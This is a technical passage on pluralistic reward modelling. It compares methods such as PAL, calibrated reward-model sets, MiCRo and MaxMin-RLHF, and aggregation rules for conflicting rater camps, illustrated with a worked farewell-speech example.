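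The speech example shows both the appeal of PAL and a problem with it. If we put the teasing speech at −1 on a line and the formal speech at 1, and leave out f, the formal speech's advantage for a rater at position a is 4a, so camp 1 belongs at 0.4 and camp 2 at −0.3. With prototypes at 0.5 and −0.5, camp 1's weight on the "formal" prototype is 0.9 and camp 2's is 0.2, which are exactly the probabilities the two camps assign to the event being formal.

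But prototypes at 1 and −1 would fit just as well, with weights of 0.7 and 0.35, so the weights needn't be probabilities. A distance-based score also favours compromises. A polite speech at 0 is closer to camp 1's ideal point than the formal speech is, so the model would predict that camp 1 prefers it. But raters who are 90% sure of a banquet may not want a speech that is only fairly formal. The learned function f could correct this by moving the polite speech off the line, if the data include enough comparisons with that speech.

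*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies the same idea to whole reward functions. It learns a few basic reward functions and gives each rater a set of weights on them, which again are never negative and add up to 1. The resulting personal reward models serve as potential jurors, which the method filters democratically and updates as preferences change.

### A set of models that matches the vote

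Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, don't try to recover raters or groups. They train several reward models with weights α_j, so that the weighted share of models preferring A matches the share of raters who do. For each pair, the predicted share is

p̂ = Σ_j α_j × (1 if R_j(A) > R_j(B), otherwise 0)

The set is calibrated to within ε if the average squared difference between p̂ and the true share is at most ε. A small set is enough. If each of k models copied the preferences of one rater chosen at random, the expected error would be at most 1/(4k), so 25 models could get within 0.01.

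Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is computationally intractable in general, so Halpern and colleagues build one step by step. They train the first model on the observed shares, calculate what it gets wrong, train the next model on those errors, and then readjust all the weights. The method needs several votes per pair but no rater IDs.

They built sets of up to eight models, based on Llama-3-8B, for MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of Reddit summaries, and PersonalLLM, where the votes come from AI scores. In many cases, two to four models matched the votes on new prompts better than any single model could, and gains tapered off after about six. This comparison is easier than it sounds because the single model always sides with the majority, which counts as predicting a share of 0% or 100%. On the farewell speeches, its squared error would be at least 0.22, while an ordinary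 Bradley–Terry model that gives the formal speech a 53% chance would have no error. The result therefore doesn't show that a set of models predicts votes better than one model's probabilities do.

Each model in a set ranks answers from one consistent point of view, so a developer can train a separate AI system on each, which a probability doesn't allow. On MultiPref, the models' rankings of new answers ranged from mildly opposed to fairly similar.

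These points of view needn't belong to any rater. For the speeches, "formal" models would have a total weight of 53% and "teasing" models 47%, though the camps are equal in size and neither is unanimous. One model in the set might combine a formal speech with a jokey invitation, which neither camp tends to do.

### What each design stores about the speeches

Suppose again that the right speech for the event is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. On the vague prompt, camp 1 then values the formal speech at 0.8 and the teasing one at −0.8, and camp 2 values them at −0.6 and 0.6. Leaving random slips aside, three of the designs would ideally store the following:

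| Design | What it stores |
|---|---|
| Distribution of scores | Formal speech: mean 0.1, spread 0.7. Teasing speech: mean −0.1, spread 0.7 |
| Mixture | Formal speech ahead by 1.6 with weight 0.5, and behind by 1.2 with weight 0.5 |
| Rater vector | Formal speech ahead by 1.6 if the vector is typical of camp 1, and behind by 1.2 if it is typical of camp 2 |

The distribution doesn't record that the raters who value one speech highly are the ones who value the other little. It treats the two scores as independent, which implies a spread of about 1.0 in their difference, when the real spread is 1.4. The spread in the formal speech's score is also hard to learn, because it shows up only as a slightly lower win rate against speeches that everyone dislikes. Against a speech worth −2 to both camps, the formal speech would win 87% of the time instead of the 89% its mean score would suggest.

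The mixture and the vector keep the split intact, but neither shows whether it comes from assumptions or tastes.

### An assumption or a person?

The difference matters when a conversation supplies the missing fact. Suppose a user whose vector is typical of camp 1 asks for a speech to give in a bar. Once the event is known to be informal, members of both camps would choose the formal speech only 12% of the time. But a reward model might simply add the effect of the text to a fixed effect for the person, so the user's vector would still include their guess about an unknown event even though this event is known. On the vague prompt, camp 1 favours the formal speech by 1.4 more than the average of the two camps. Adding that 1.4 to the −2 that the bar implies gives a prediction that this user would choose the formal speech 35% of the time. For a camp 2 user planning a banquet, the model would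 predict 65% instead of 88%.

A model trained only on vague prompts has no evidence that the vector should stop mattering when a prompt states the fact. Adding prompts that state it, and having the same raters judge both kinds, lets a sufficiently flexible model learn that the vector matters when the prompt leaves the fact out but not when it mentions a bar. Personal tastes would still carry over, as they should.

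MiCRo's router comes closer to representing an assumption, because its weights depend on the context. If the prompt mentions a banquet, the router can put all its weight on camp 1's head. That head still reflects camp 1's original doubt about the setting, so its reward gap is 1.6 instead of 2. If the prompt mentions a bar, the router can use camp 2's head, which favours the teasing speech by 1.2 instead of 2. In both cases the model prefers the right speech but by too small a margin, unless the heads were also trained on prompts that state the setting.

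PAL and the weighted reward functions in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* are surprisingly well suited in form to hidden priors. If each basic reward function gave the value of an answer in one situation, a rater's weights would be the probabilities that rater assigns to the situations. These weights would have to change with the prompt. If the prompt mentions a banquet, for example, every rater's weights would have to move to the formal situation. Weights that are fixed for each person describe taste better than they describe priors. One version of PAL makes the ideal point depend on the prompt as well as the rater, and it could learn this behaviour from suitable data.

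The remaining designs represent the disagreement itself, but not the raters or their assumptions. A distribution or a margin records how much raters disagree, and Halpern and colleagues' set of models reproduces the proportion of raters who prefer each response.

### When the system must give one answer

Halpern and colleagues suggest that an AI system with several reward models could show a range of answers, let the user pick a point of view, or choose one at random in proportion to the weights. Random choice keeps creative work varied, but it would be a poor way to pick a speech for a particular party.

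If the system must give everyone the same answer, the developer needs a rule for combining the camps' scores R_k. Three common ones are:

- **Average value:** choose the answer with the highest Σ_k π_k R_k(a), where π_k is camp k's share of raters.
- **Protecting the worst-off:** choose the answer whose lowest score in any camp is highest.
- **Limiting regret:** for each camp, subtract the answer's score from that of the camp's favourite. Choose the answer for which the largest of these losses is smallest.

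MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues, follows the worst-off rule. Shen and colleagues describe it as fitting a mixture of Bradley–Terry models by assigning each data point to a single group, then optimizing for the minority.

Let the polite speech be worth 0.2 at either kind of event. The rules then give these results:

| Speech | Camp 1 | Camp 2 | Average, equal camps | Average, four to one | Lowest score | Largest regret |
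|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| Teasing | −0.8 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.52 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| Polite | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

When the camps are equal in size, all three rules choose the polite speech. If camp 1 is four times as large, the average favours the formal speech, but the other two rules still choose the polite one because they ignore camp size.

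Comparisons don't provide everything these rules need. Subtracting 3 from all of camp 2's scores would change none of its predicted choices, but camp 2 would then be the worse-off camp whatever the system did, so the worst-off rule would switch to the teasing speech. A developer using this rule needs to set a common zero, for example by giving a plain refusal a score of zero in every camp. The subtraction doesn't change the result of the average or regret rules, but all three rules depend on scale. If one camp's members choose more consistently, its fitted scores lie further apart and it gains influence, even if its members don't care more.

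Poddar and colleagues ran into the scale problem when training AI systems for different users. They replaced each raw score with the average probability that the user would prefer that answer to others in the data. This puts every user on a scale from 0 to 1, but it limits how much weight a strong preference can have, much like the Borda count that pooled training uses.

When camps split over values, their scores describe what people want, so it makes sense to ask how to treat the camps fairly. Averaging suits frequent, low-stakes choices, where a camp that loses one choice may win another, provided the developer can compare how strongly each camp feels. The worst-off rule suits cases like the Pell Grants, where a small group has far more at stake than everyone else. But it can let a tiny camp decide the result, even if that camp consists of careless raters or holds a harmful view. Limiting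 regret is a reasonable middle course when the camps' scores have no common zero, because it considers only what each camp loses compared with its own favourite.

**Splits over facts** need a different calculation, because giving a camp's guess fair weight doesn't make it more accurate. If only one user in five is planning a formal event, the teasing speech is the best single choice, but none of the rules in the table selects it. It averages 0.6, compared with 0.2 for the polite speech.

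The developer should apply the rules to situations instead of camps. If the developer knows how common each situation is, it is natural to judge each answer by its average value. If the frequencies are unknown, or a mistake would be serious, it is safer to judge each answer by its value in the worst situation. This favors the polite speech, which is never worth less than 0.2, while the formal and teasing speeches can each be worth −1. The 1st-percentile rule in distributional preference learning is similarly cautious, but it doesn't distinguish between an answer that scores badly because of an unlikely situation and one that scores badly because some people dislike it.

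### Choosing a design

The available data rule out several designs. Rater vectors and PAL require records of which choices came from the same person, and calibrated sets require several votes per pair. If a developer has only one anonymous label per pair, the options are a distribution of scores, a margin with simulated votes, or a mixture whose heads may not match any camp.

| Design | Data needed | Extra cost | Chief risk |
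|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of scores | Anonymous comparisons | One or a few more outputs | Treating all disagreement as a reason for caution |
| Distribution with two thresholds | Split votes and two quality labels per answer | Labels from people or AI judges | Learning an AI judge's opinion instead of raters' disagreement |
| Margin | Several votes per pair, real or simulated | Ten AI judgments per pair in the published test | Simulated votes that understate disagreement |
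| MiCRo | Anonymous comparisons and about 50 examples per context | Small heads and a router | Heads that match no real camp |
| Rater vector | Several choices from each rater and each new user | An encoder and repeated samples of raters' choices | Ignoring the rater, or carrying a guess into a conversation that states the fact |
| PAL | Several choices from each rater and each new user | A small network and a few weights per person | Mistaking weights for beliefs, or uncertainty for moderation |
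| Calibrated set | Several votes per pair | One full training run per reward model, plus one per AI system | Points of view that nobody holds |

A developer can save money by combining designs. A reward model that predicts a distribution of scores is cheap to train on existing data, and it can help the developer choose prompts for an intervention test with identified raters. Separate scores for each camp are worth paying for only where raters still disagree after the prompt states the relevant fact.
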